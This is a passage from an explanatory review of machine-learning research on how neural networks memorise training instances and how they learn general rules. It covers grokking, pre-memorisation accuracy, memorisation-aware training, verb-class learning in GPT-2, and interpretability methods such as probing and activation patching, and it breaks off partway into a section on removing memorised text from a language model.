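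These results are compatible with Feldman and Zhang's, because rare instances can depend most on storage and still be the last to be reproduced. Suppose a string has two parts that each follow one of four rules, and the most common rule is 16 times as common as the rarest. A string that uses the most common rule twice is then 256 times as probable as one that uses the rarest rule twice, so the rare string takes eight more bits to specify, even for a model that knows the grammar. The model has to store more information about the rare string before it can reproduce it, which would explain why it reproduces that string later. Without the stored information, the model would also be less likely to produce the rare string than the common one, so reproducing the rare string depends more on storage.

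The tasks also differ. A classifier that memorises an odd photograph in CIFAR-100 only has to store which of 100 classes it belongs to, which takes at most about 6.6 bits, while a diffusion model has to reproduce the whole image. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite Feldman and Zhang as support for the view that networks memorise outliers first, and conclude that their own results refute it. But Feldman and Zhang didn't measure the order in which their networks memorised photographs. A more direct comparison would be to train diffusion models with and without particular images and count how often each model produces them.

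Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether language models follow the same order. Zhang and colleagues' scores for text are consistent with both findings. Unusual documents, which depend heavily on storage, had the highest scores, while the hardest documents had low scores because the models hadn't learned them.

The diffusion models also began to copy parts of training strings before they copied whole ones. Some overlap is expected even from a model that copies nothing, so the researchers estimated the excess as

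λ = (share of generated parts found in training − *f*) / (1 − *f*),

where *f* is the share of all valid parts that occur in the training data. For example, if training contains 20% of the valid parts and 36% of the parts a model generates are among them, λ is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. The measure treats any excess as copying, including an excess that has another cause, so it tends to overestimate. But it can detect stored fragments in a model that never reproduces a complete training string.

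### Storing exceptions while learning the rule

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied when a learner can learn a rule and also store instances that the rule doesn't explain. Each input **x** in their model is a list of random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule,

y = sign(**w** · **x**),

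where **w** is a fixed list of weights that the learner doesn't know. With probability ε, the label is a coin flip, which the researchers call a fact. The learner isn't told which labels are facts.

After training, the researchers calculate two errors:

- **Memorisation error:** the share of facts in the training data that the learner gets wrong.
- **Generalisation error:** the share of new inputs for which the learner's answer differs from the rule's.

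A learner that has learned only the rule has a generalisation error of 0% and a memorisation error of 50%, because the coin flips match the rule half the time. A pure lookup table has a memorisation error of 0% and a generalisation error of 50%. Training accuracy wouldn't distinguish them well, because if 10% of the labels are facts, the rule-only learner still gets 95% of the training labels right.

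The balance between the two errors depends partly on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A stronger penalty makes the learner fit fewer of the facts but often helps it find the rule. For a simple linear classifier, no strength of penalty makes both errors low.

Kernel methods, which compute an answer from an input's similarity to every training input, can do better. The researchers use two numbers to describe a kernel, μ₁ for the part that can learn the rule and μ⋆ for the part that can store facts. The storage part responds strongly to a repeated training input but hardly at all to a new one, because random high-dimensional inputs have almost no similarity to each other. A kernel method can therefore store a fact with little effect on its other answers.

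For one standard training method, the penalty that gives the lowest generalisation error is

λ = max(μ₁² (π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆², 0).

If 10% of the labels are facts, the coefficient of μ₁² is 0.94. When μ⋆² is at least 0.94 × μ₁², the best penalty is practically zero, and the learner stores every fact. But if μ⋆² is above that threshold, it learns the rule less well than it could with a better kernel. When μ⋆² is below the threshold, the learner finds the rule best with a non-negligible penalty, which makes it forget some facts.

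At the exact balance point, the learner stores every fact, including all the exceptions to the rule, and reaches the lowest generalisation error possible with this method. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, that error is 20.84%. The best possible learner, which knows how the data were produced but not the weights **w**, would reach 20.08%, only 0.76 percentage points lower.

Farné and colleagues then tested neural networks on photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule to learn was to label cats +1 and dogs −1. The facts to memorise were the random labels given to 1,228 photographs of cars, out of 6,144 training photographs in total. They trained each network without a penalty, froze everything except the final layer, and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths.

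| Network | Result with the penalty that is best for cats and dogs |
|---|---|
| Two layers with random, untrained features | Forgets a substantial share of the car labels |
| Two trained layers | Better on cats and dogs, and forgets fewer car labels |
| Four trained layers | Best of the three on cats and dogs, and gets every car label right |

The four-layer network provides good evidence that one network can both store instances and generalise. It can't have got all 1,228 random labels right by following a rule, or classified new cats and dogs by looking them up. But its task is easier than the one in the theoretical model, where facts and rule-following examples look alike. A network can easily tell cars from animals, so it could learn a rule for the animals and keep a separate list for the cars. Giving random labels to some of the cats and dogs would be a harder test, because the network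 would then have to store exceptions to its rule.

A tester can do this with the puzzles made from eight operations by changing the generator's rate of exceptions. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 training problems have a random wrong answer. If the network reproduces 98% of those wrong answers, it has stored those instances. If it also solves 96% of problems with the 16 held-out pairings, it has learned the operations. A network can therefore store instances and still have learned the rule, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

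## What the course of training reveals

A network that reproduces wrong answers from its training data and also solves new problems may have learned the rule before or after it memorised those answers. Its final scores can be the same either way. A tester can find out which came first by running the same tests on each checkpoint, a copy of the weights that a developer saves at intervals during training.

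### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early and gets new cases right only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered this in small networks that had to fill in the missing entries of tables like the addition table. One table was for division modulo 97, in which 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about its digits or size.

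The network trained on half of the 9,312 entries and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights). Its accuracy on the other half improved little until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Perfect training accuracy with poor test accuracy at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of what a network could learn from the same data with more training.

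The delay between memorising and generalising depends heavily on the amount of data. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the entries, each one-point reduction in that percentage raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% makes the wait five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out entries rose more nearly together. A network may also never generalise. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network didn't generalise within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table. In the invented languages that Wang and colleagues studied, generalisation came before memorisation.

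A late jump in accuracy doesn't always mean that a network has stopped memorising and started to understand. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) describes a similar jump in a model that multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. The model learns to imitate another model of the same kind. If it has fewer weights than training examples, it can't fit random answers, so it can't memorise the training set.

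An answer counts as correct if its squared error is below a threshold ε. The accuracy then depends only on the loss L, which is the average squared error:

accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is a standard function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Late in training, the loss on new examples is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss, where λ is the number of weights divided by the number of training examples. With 810 weights and 1,000 examples, that makes it 100 times as large. In the table, both losses fall to a tenth of their value from one row to the next.

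| Training loss | Training accuracy | Loss on new examples | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5ε | 47% | 250ε | 5% |
| 0.25ε | 95% | 25ε | 16% |
| 0.025ε | 100% | 2.5ε | 47% |
| 0.0025ε | 100% | 0.25ε | 95% |

In the model that Levi and colleagues study, the loss on new examples falls at the same rate throughout training, but accuracy rises late and steeply because an example counts as correct only once its error falls below a threshold. They conclude that this late rise, known as grokking, is an artefact of how they define accuracy.

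This explanation probably doesn't cover the division table, where the loss on held-out entries rose between about 100 and 100,000 steps before falling. In the linear model, it falls throughout. A tester should therefore plot the loss as well as the accuracy. Finding out what the network computes after the change still requires studying its internals, because the curves don't show it.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks and arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which predict from similarity to the training data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from tasks like the division table. They trace the delay to a mismatch in how the training and test losses depend on the overall size of the weights. A late rise in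 test accuracy is therefore not by itself a sign that a network has found an abstract rule.

In large language models, it's hard to say when memorisation is complete, because training introduces different texts at different times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) measures memorisation by the loss on samples of the training text, and generalisation by scores on standard benchmarks after further training to follow instructions. A late rise in a benchmark score could therefore come from delayed generalisation from old text or from useful text introduced later. To separate the two, a tester would have to continue training without new text and see whether the score still rises.

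### Accuracy before the model copies solutions

Fine-tuned language models often end up reproducing every worked solution in their training data, even when they do well on new problems. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at what a model could do with each training problem before it began to copy the solution. The method works for mathematics because a problem has one right answer but many ways to reach it. In one training problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A model that writes out the training solution exactly has probably copied it, but one that reaches 72 in its own words hasn't.

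They measure closeness to the training solution by its perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) log P(solution | problem)),

where n is the number of tokens in the solution and P is the probability that the model gives to the whole of it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of every token, and 2 means that it gives each one a probability of a half on average. Once the perplexity falls below a threshold, the problem counts as memorised. This is a narrower meaning than dependence on a training instance, because a model could learn an answer from an instance without learning the wording of its solution.

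A problem's pre-memorisation accuracy is the model's highest accuracy on it at any checkpoint before the perplexity fell below the threshold, or the model's current accuracy if that is lower. In this invented example, the threshold is 1.3 and the tester checks two problems after each pass through the training data.

| Pass | Problem A: accuracy | Problem A: perplexity | Problem B: accuracy | Problem B: perplexity |
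|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.5 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.8 | 10% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.5 | 100% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.1 | 100% | 1.0 |

The model ends training with perfect accuracy on both problems, but its pre-memorisation accuracy is 80% on A and 10% on B. If half the training problems were like A and half like B, the predicted accuracy on new problems would be 45%.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on two datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics). They varied the learning rate, the number of training passes and the amount of data, and compared average pre-memorisation accuracy with test accuracy at many checkpoints. The table shows R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that this average accounts for, from an earlier version of the paper (2024).

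| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The predictions were in the right order and close to the actual scores. Three older measures did worse at predicting the gap between training and test accuracy on GSM8K. The best of them had a correlation of −0.72 with the gap, compared with 0.98 for the new measure.

This success is partly unsurprising. A problem whose solution the model can't yet reproduce is much like a new problem in practice, so accuracy on it should resemble accuracy on a test set from the same source. The researchers also used test scores to set the threshold, choosing the value that gave the best prediction. They found that one to three training runs were enough to set it, and that it then worked for other runs and for test problems they hadn't used to choose it. A developer still needs some test problems for each new model and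 dataset. The result also doesn't extend to problems with an unfamiliar structure, because the test problems came from the same source as the training problems.

Pre-memorisation accuracy is the model's accuracy on a training problem before it memorises the solution. It is more useful for individual training problems, because a final accuracy of 100% can't show whether the model memorised the solution or learned to solve the problem. Kang and colleagues checked this by making the model start its solution with "First" or "We know that", which training solutions rarely begin with. Accuracy fell much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy than on those with high pre-memorisation accuracy. The unusual openings can't explain the difference, since both kinds of problem had the same ones. Problems with low scores tend to be harder, but that fits the explanation that the model had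 memorised their solutions. When it could no longer follow a stored solution, it had to solve the problem itself, which it had rarely managed before memorising the solution.

The researchers also used the measure to choose new training data. When they added problems like those with low pre-memorisation accuracy, they needed about half as much data to reach the same test accuracy on GSM8K as when they added problems at random.

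### How stored exceptions can protect a false rule

Good accuracy before memorisation doesn't show that a network has learned a pattern that transfers, because it may have learned a false regularity. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes how memorising the exceptions can then stop the network from finding the true regularity. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and in 90% of the training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal's shape, so the network learns it first and gets 90% of the photographs right. It can get the other 10% right by learning the shape, or by memorising incidental details of each photograph, such as a particular arrangement of stones.

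Once it has stored the details, training hardly changes it any more. The usual loss for one photograph is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Each photograph then pushes up the network's score for the right answer with a strength of

1 − p.

If the network mistakes a photograph of a cow on sand for a camel and gives "cow" a probability of p = 0.1, the training signal from that photograph has a strength of 1 − p = 0.9. Once the network has memorised the photograph and p has risen to 0.999, the strength is only 0.001. When this is true of every photograph, there is almost no training signal left to make the network learn the animal's shape.

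Bayat and colleagues tested this with simulated data, where one number stood for the animal, another for the background and the rest for incidental details. Without the details, the model learned the background first, then had to shift to the animal, and classified new exceptions correctly. With the details, it memorised the training exceptions and got new ones wrong. Because the two versions differ only in the details, this is good evidence for the mechanism. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model trained on enough data with such details will fit all its training examples and classify every new one by its background.

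In the example with cows and camels, such a model would get 100% of the training photographs right, 90% of new photographs from the same source, and 50% of photographs whose background is unrelated to the animal. An ordinary held-out set would make it look like a good model with occasional errors. A tester with checkpoints can track accuracy separately on the exceptions in the training data and on held-out exceptions. If accuracy rises only on the training exceptions, the network is storing them, and if it rises on both, the network is learning something that applies to new exceptions.

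Their remedy, memorisation-aware training, has three steps:

1. They train two networks on random halves of the data, and have each one classify the half it didn't train on.
2. They turn these answers into a probability q for each possible answer to each training example. The probability shows what a network would say about the example without having stored it.
3. They train a new network on all the data, adding log q to its score for each answer before they calculate the loss.

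Suppose a set contains 90 ordinary photographs, where q for the right answer is 0.9, and ten exceptions, where it is 0.1. Before the new network has learned anything, each ordinary photograph pushes with a strength of 0.1 and each exception with 0.9. The ordinary photographs push towards using the background with a total strength of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the exceptions cancel this out by pushing against it with 10 × 0.9 = 9. All 100 photographs still push towards using the animal, so the network learns to use the animal.

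The next table shows each method's accuracy on its worst group, such as water birds photographed on land. The methods used information about the groups only to choose between versions of the trained network.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware training | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs of birds) | 72.6% | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 47.2% | 90.5% | 88.1% |
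| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The gains over ordinary training were large on the photographs and smaller on text. Average accuracy fell by three to seven points on every dataset except CivilComments, which is expected when a network stops using a clue that usually works. It's less clear that the third step matters. Without group information, an earlier method that also used the mistakes of networks trained on halves of the data did equally well on Waterbirds, slightly worse on CelebA and MultiNLI, and four points better on CivilComments.

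The researchers also estimated memorisation scores for Waterbirds, like those Feldman and Zhang measured by leaving examples out of training. After ordinary training, birds on unusual backgrounds had higher scores than the rest. After memorisation-aware training, the scores were lower overall and about the same for both groups.

Storing exceptions doesn't always have this effect. In the experiments of Farné and colleagues, the exceptions had random labels, so the network had no better rule to learn. Bayat and colleagues got both outcomes in a small task where a model had to learn a curve from noisy points. When the incidental details were very faint, the model learned the curve and used the details only to store the noise. When the details were ten times stronger, the model used them to store much of what the curve would have explained.

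### Do language models learn classes before individual words?

Checkpoints are also central evidence in a dispute about whether language models learn abstractions or instances first. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, studied how GPT-2 small learned about verbs. A sentence that begins "Chipotle gave away free burritos to the" probably continues with a recipient, while one that begins "Toby accordingly goes to the" probably continues with a place. A model could first learn what verbs like "give" and "sell" have in common, or it could first learn how each verb is used and group them later.

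At each checkpoint, the researchers collected the model's probabilities for the next word after many sentence beginnings and averaged them for each verb. They then measured the distance between two verbs' lists of probabilities, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is entropy. The distance is zero if the lists are identical and about 0.69 if they have no words in common. Learning about individual verbs shows up as growing distances between verbs of the same class. Learning about classes shows up when a verb is consistently further from verbs of the other class than from verbs of its own.

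During GPT-2's training, the classes for 35 verbs of giving and 36 verbs of motion separated about 50 steps before verbs within a class began to move apart. For two smaller classes, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. In a baseline program that only counts the words following each verb, individual verbs moved apart before the classes did. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards forming abstractions.

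Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, tried the same measures on simulated pure memorisers. These learners estimate each verb's probabilities only from that verb's own data, so nothing they learn about "give" can affect "sell". The simulations used 71 verbs and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Each verb had 50 preferred words, some common to all the verbs, some to its class and some its own. The onset of each kind of learning had a fixed criterion:

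- **Classes:** at least 10% of the verbs are significantly further from the other class than from their own, in a test that uses only the ranking of the distances.
- **Individual verbs:** the average distance within a class stays above 0.01 for three checks in a row.

The criterion for classes is relative, while the one for individual verbs is an absolute threshold. This matters most for what the researchers call the zero-sensitivity learner, which moves smoothly from knowing nothing to knowing each verb's true probabilities:

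estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true probabilities,

where α rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that at α = 0.02 the typical distance is 0.0004 within a class and 0.0005 between classes. The ranking is already right, so the classes count as learned. While α is small, the distances grow roughly with its square, so the distance within a class reaches 0.01 only when α is about five times as large, at 0.10. The learner has been acquiring both kinds of information at the same rate, but the relative criterion detects it sooner.

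In 5,400 runs with different settings, the classes came first in 85%, individual verbs in 12%, and at least one criterion was never met in the remaining 3%. The exceptions mostly occurred when the verbs of a class shared few preferred words and differed a lot in how strongly they preferred them. The ranking was then too inconsistent for the relative test to pass early.

Real learners see one word at a time, and chance affects which words come first. The other simulated learner therefore counts words, as Jian and Manning's baseline does, and adds a small constant k to every count:

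estimated probability of a word = (count + k) / (n + kV),

where n is the number of words seen after the verb and V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding k is called smoothing. Suppose two verbs have each occurred once, followed by different words. With k = 0.01, each verb's word gets a probability of about 9%, and the distance between the verbs is 0.059, which is already far above the threshold. With k = 1, the word gets only 0.2%, and the distance is 0.0002. A lightly smoothed learner therefore seems to learn individual verbs first, because single observations affect it so much.

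| k | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Same time | Criterion not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% | 17% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

None of these learners is capable of abstraction, so the order of learning can't show whether a learner has that ability. Houghton and Kapatsinski add that GPT-2 may still learn abstractions first, but they argue that this evidence doesn't establish that it does.

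The argument about the logic of the test is convincing, but it's less clear that smoothing explains the difference between GPT-2 and the counting baseline on real text. The baseline used k = 0.5. At that value the simulated learner showed each order about equally often, but the baseline clearly learned individual verbs before classes. Real verbs differ greatly in frequency, and when the simulation used unequal frequencies, the order changed only at a k of 3 to 5. Rerunning the counting baseline on the original text with increasingly large values of k would test the explanation. If the classes never come first, the simulation has left out something that matters.

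Some of Jian and Manning's other evidence has the same weakness. They tracked the probabilities of four typical nouns, such as "family" after verbs of giving and "airport" after verbs of motion, and found that these probabilities rose and fell together for verbs of the same class. The zero-sensitivity learner would produce the same pattern, because each of its probabilities moves steadily towards its final value, and verbs of the same class have similar final values.

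Houghton and Kapatsinski question whether a neural network's knowledge of a word can be separated from its knowledge of the word's class. What a model learns about "give" includes most of what "give" has in common with "sell", so there may be no separate knowledge of the class. They also suggest that GPT-2 resembles a heavily smoothed learner because it balances the data on a word against averages for the word's class. But a model that does this uses what it learned from some verbs to make predictions about others, which their own learners can't do.

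That difference suggests a better test than the order of onset. A developer could remove from the training data every sentence in which "sell" comes before "to the", keep the other uses of "sell", and retrain the model. A learner that treats each verb separately could not predict what follows "sell … to the". If the new model predicts recipients there, it must have learned this from other verbs, and its checkpoints would show whether it did so before or after it learned the patterns specific to those verbs.

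## Looking for stored answers and general procedures inside the network

Training curves show when a network starts to get new problems right, but not how. A network that uses a general procedure with several steps has to compute intermediate values before it reaches the answer, while a network that has stored the answer doesn't need them. A tester can list those values, look for them in the network's internal activity, and then change them to see whether the answer changes as it would if the network were using the procedure.

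### Replacing a value in a two-step sum

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At every layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and these lists are its activity. Suppose a network answers 3 + 4 + 5 correctly with 12. If it adds the numbers from left to right, its activity must at some point represent the first total, 3 + 4 = 7. The tester can check this in three steps:

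1. Record the network's activity on thousands of similar sums, and train a probe to read the first total from it. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, which just multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it works well on new sums when it reads the activity at the equals sign in layer 6.
2. Run the network on another sum, 8 + 6 + 2, whose first total is 14, and save the activity at the equals sign in layer 6.
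3. Run the network on 3 + 4 + 5 again, replace its activity at that place with the saved activity, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

| Answer after the replacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 19 | The network adds the third number to the first total, which is now 14 |
| 12 | The network doesn't use the activity at that place, or it has another copy of the first total |
| 16 | The saved activity already contained the third number or the answer to the other sum |
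| Any other number | The replacement disrupted the network |

Only 19 is good evidence for the procedure. As a control, the tester should also copy the activity from 2 + 5 + 9, where the first total is also 7. The answer should then stay at 12. If it changes, the activity at that place carries something besides the first total. Researchers call this method activation patching, and it works for any value that a procedure must compute, such as a later move in a chess position.

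A replacement can make an answer less likely without changing it, so researchers often measure the network's score for the right answer instead. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, use

faithfulness = (S_patched − S_other) / (S_original − S_other),

where each S is the average score of the right answer to the original problem. S_original comes from an ordinary run on that problem, S_other from an ordinary run on the other problem, and S_patched from the run with the replacement. If 12 scores 10 on the original sum, 2 on the other sum and 4 after the replacement, the faithfulness is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25. A value near 1 means that the replacement made little difference.

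Du and colleagues applied this to a small network they had trained to add four-digit numbers. They replaced the output of attention, the mechanism that copies information from one token to another. Faithfulness fell to 0.02 when they did this at the equals sign in the first layer, but stayed at 0.96 or above at every other token, in any layer. So the network collects the digits it needs at the equals sign, mostly in its first layer.

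### Why finding a value doesn't show that the network uses it

Suppose the probe reads the partial sum 7 from the activity on 3 + 4 + 5, but the network has also stored 12 as the answer to this sum. The network may then not use the 7, in which case replacing it with 14 would not change the answer. The probe's result would be the same whether the network added the numbers or retrieved a stored answer.

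A probe can also compute part of the answer itself. In four-digit addition, a probe that learned the total of each pair of leading digits would get the first digit of the answer right about half the time, even if the network had added nothing. For 3012 + 2473, it would add 3 and 2 to get 5, which is right because nothing carries over from the hundreds. Du and colleagues therefore used the "logit lens", which applies the network's final step to the activity of an earlier layer. It needs no training, so it can't learn to add. A tester who needs a trained probe can try the same probe on a network with random weights. If the probe still finds the value, it is probably working it out from the digits.

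Interventions can also mislead, especially when they have no effect. Du and colleagues trained another network to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Two of its attention heads, which are separate copying units within a layer, read the word "mentor". Removing one didn't fully break the chain of reasoning, so the researchers had to remove both to see how much the network depended on that word.

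### A general procedure recovered from the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example of a complete procedure found inside a network. They studied small networks that had grokked addition with a fixed modulus. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37.

The networks represented each number as a rotation. On a clock face with 113 positions, 100 is a turn through 100/113 of the circle and 50 is a turn through 50/113. Together they make one full turn plus 37/113 of another, so the hand ends up at 37. A full turn brings the hand back to where it started, so the remainder needs no separate step.

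A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Two standard identities then give the combined rotation:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

From these values, the network can give each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right. One frequency isn't enough in practice, because the neighbouring answers score almost as well. The right answer, 37, scores 1 at both *k* = 1 and *k* = 40, while 38 scores 0.998 at *k* = 1 and −0.61 at *k* = 40. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for 37 and 0.39 for 38. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues found patterns with three to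 eight frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues found the rotations in both the weights and the activity. They then confirmed the procedure with ablations, removing particular frequencies and measuring how the network's performance changed. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the hypothesis predicts which few frequencies the network needs and how it combines them.

They also used the procedure to reinterpret grokking. The networks first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotations, and finally lost the memorised components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that noise from the memorised solution interferes with the general one until this last phase. A network may therefore contain much of a general procedure while still getting most new problems wrong.

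This success is hard to repeat on large models. The networks had a single layer and learned one exact task. Other networks solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for a modulus of 113, and that changing the training settings could change the mechanism. So finding a procedure in one network doesn't show that another network uses it.

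Failure to find a procedure is weak evidence that a network doesn't have one, because the procedure may be present but hard to recognise. In networks trained on modular multiplication, earlier researchers had found activity spread over all the frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the pattern becomes simple when you write the numbers as powers of a fixed number and arrange them by exponent. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so you can multiply them by adding the exponents. The result is 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 does leave a remainder of 1. The network was adding rotations on a circle where the numbers are ordered by exponent.

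### Rules of thumb in ordinary arithmetic

Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B uses rules of thumb for arithmetic, which suggests that language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text use less tidy methods than networks trained on modular addition. But Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that language models use trigonometry to add, as those networks do.

The rule-of-thumb and rotation accounts may partly describe the same thing. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 responds to every tenth number, which you could describe as following a rule of thumb or as responding to one position on a circle of ten. An intervention could help decide between the two descriptions. If the model uses rotation, turning its representation of one number through three-tenths of that circle should raise the last digit of the answer by 3 in every sum. If it uses a collection of separate rules,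 the same change should work for some sums and fail for others.

A network might also reach near-perfect accuracy within a fixed range using only rules of thumb. Du and colleagues' network for four-digit addition got almost every new sum right, yet one of its units responded when the total was between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a step in column addition. They used this network to study how a model that can add also stores wrong answers.

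### Wrong answers that depend on a working procedure

The network trained on 40,000 sums, 2,000 of which had a random wrong answer that differed from the right one in every digit. For example, one of these sums might be 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the right answer is 5485.

The questions about relationships worked in a similar way. The crush of Adam's mentor, for example, is Helen, because Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen. Drew is the intermediate value, which a network doesn't have to compute if it has memorised the answer to the whole question. Du and colleagues invented three groups of 20 people and 20 relations. They trained the network on sentences that stated every individual fact and on 6,400 of the 8,000 possible two-step questions, and gave 5% of these training questions a random wrong answer.

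By the end of training, both networks solved new problems and reproduced the memorised wrong answers with near-perfect accuracy. Earlier in training, they had correctly answered the problems whose wrong answers they later memorised, so they learned the general procedure first.

The networks still ran the procedure after memorising the wrong answers. In the third of the addition network's four layers, the logit lens gave the right first digit for about 50% of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. By the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. Adding the leading digits without the carry would also give the right digit about half the time, so the network may not have finished the addition by the third layer, but it had clearly started. For the two-step questions, a probe in one of the middle layers identified the right final person more than 30% of the time,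 compared with 5% by chance.

Du and colleagues found even clearer evidence with a simpler test. When they gave the addition network the correct first digit of a wrongly labelled sum, it wrote the remaining digits correctly in almost every case. For 3012 + 2473, this means the network is given 5 and writes 485, although it never saw 5485 as the answer to this sum in training.

The researchers then disturbed parts of the two networks. To remove information about the intermediate person, they trained a probe to identify that person, removed the part of the activity that the probe used, and repeated this until new probes were right less than 10% of the time. As a baseline, they removed a random direction from the activity instead.

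| What the researchers disturbed | Effect on new problems | Effect on memorised wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediate person, such as Drew | Severe | Substantial, but milder |
| Attention heads that read the first person or either relation | Large | Milder |
| Attention heads that read the thousands digits | Large | Smaller |
| Attention heads that read the hundreds digits | Slight | About the same as for the thousands digits |
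| Units in the addition network, reset to their activity before memorisation | Slight | Severe |

The first row is the most surprising, because removing Drew damaged the memorised answer too. The memory seems to use what the general procedure has already computed, although the network could have linked each question directly to its wrong answer.

Du and colleagues conclude that the networks have no look-up table, because damaging one part of the input weakens a memory without destroying it. This is good evidence against a table that needs an exact match, but it doesn't rule out one that accepts partial matches, because memories in such a table would also weaken gradually.

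In the addition network, the researchers traced some memories to individual units. For 3536 + 4028, the right answer is 7564, but the network memorised 6108. The unit that responds to totals between 7,000 and 9,000 should be active for this sum. Its activity was 2.07 before memorisation and 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums was mostly the same, if slightly noisier. The network had stored the exception by slightly changing a rule of thumb it already used.

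### Why there may be no separate memory to find

Checking which part of a network is active may not show whether it is recalling a stored answer or working one out, because *Reason to Rote* found that the two processes share many connections. In the network for two-step questions, about 19% of the connections mattered for new questions and 37% for memorised ones. Around 95% of those that mattered for new questions also mattered for memorised ones. Some of this overlap could come from reading the question, but that can't explain the damage caused by removing the intermediate person.

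This makes the usual evidence harder to interpret. Finding the right intermediate value doesn't show that the network used it to derive its answer, because the value is also there when the answer is a memorised mistake. Removing the value and finding that the answer gets worse doesn't show this either, because removal also damages memorised answers. Even changing the value and seeing the answer change to match could mislead. Suppose a network has memorised the right answer to 3 + 4 + 5 and can also add. Replacing the intermediate value, 7, with 14 might disrupt the memory, so that the network adds 14 and 5 to get 19. The test would then show that the network can add, but not that its original 12 came from addition.

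The memorised answers depend on the general procedure much more than it depends on them. Resetting units to their earlier activity removed the memorised answers but did little harm to performance on new sums. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, the memorised components also disappeared while the general procedure remained. But those networks memorised before they had a procedure to build on, and all their training answers were correct, so the memories became unnecessary. These differences may explain why memorisation and the general procedure looked more separate in those networks.

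Du and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on clean tasks with few errors. They found the same change from right to memorised answers between layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a larger design with half a billion weights, but they also trained that from scratch, on addition. A language model that learned arithmetic from ordinary text, or that writes out its reasoning, might store exceptions differently.

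### Removing memorised text from a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised material from a language model while keeping its general abilities. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when you move the weights in a particular direction. For one memorised text, the curvature can be very high in the direction that the text depends on. But other texts don't depend on that direction, so its average curvature over a large collection is low. These invented numbers show the effect:

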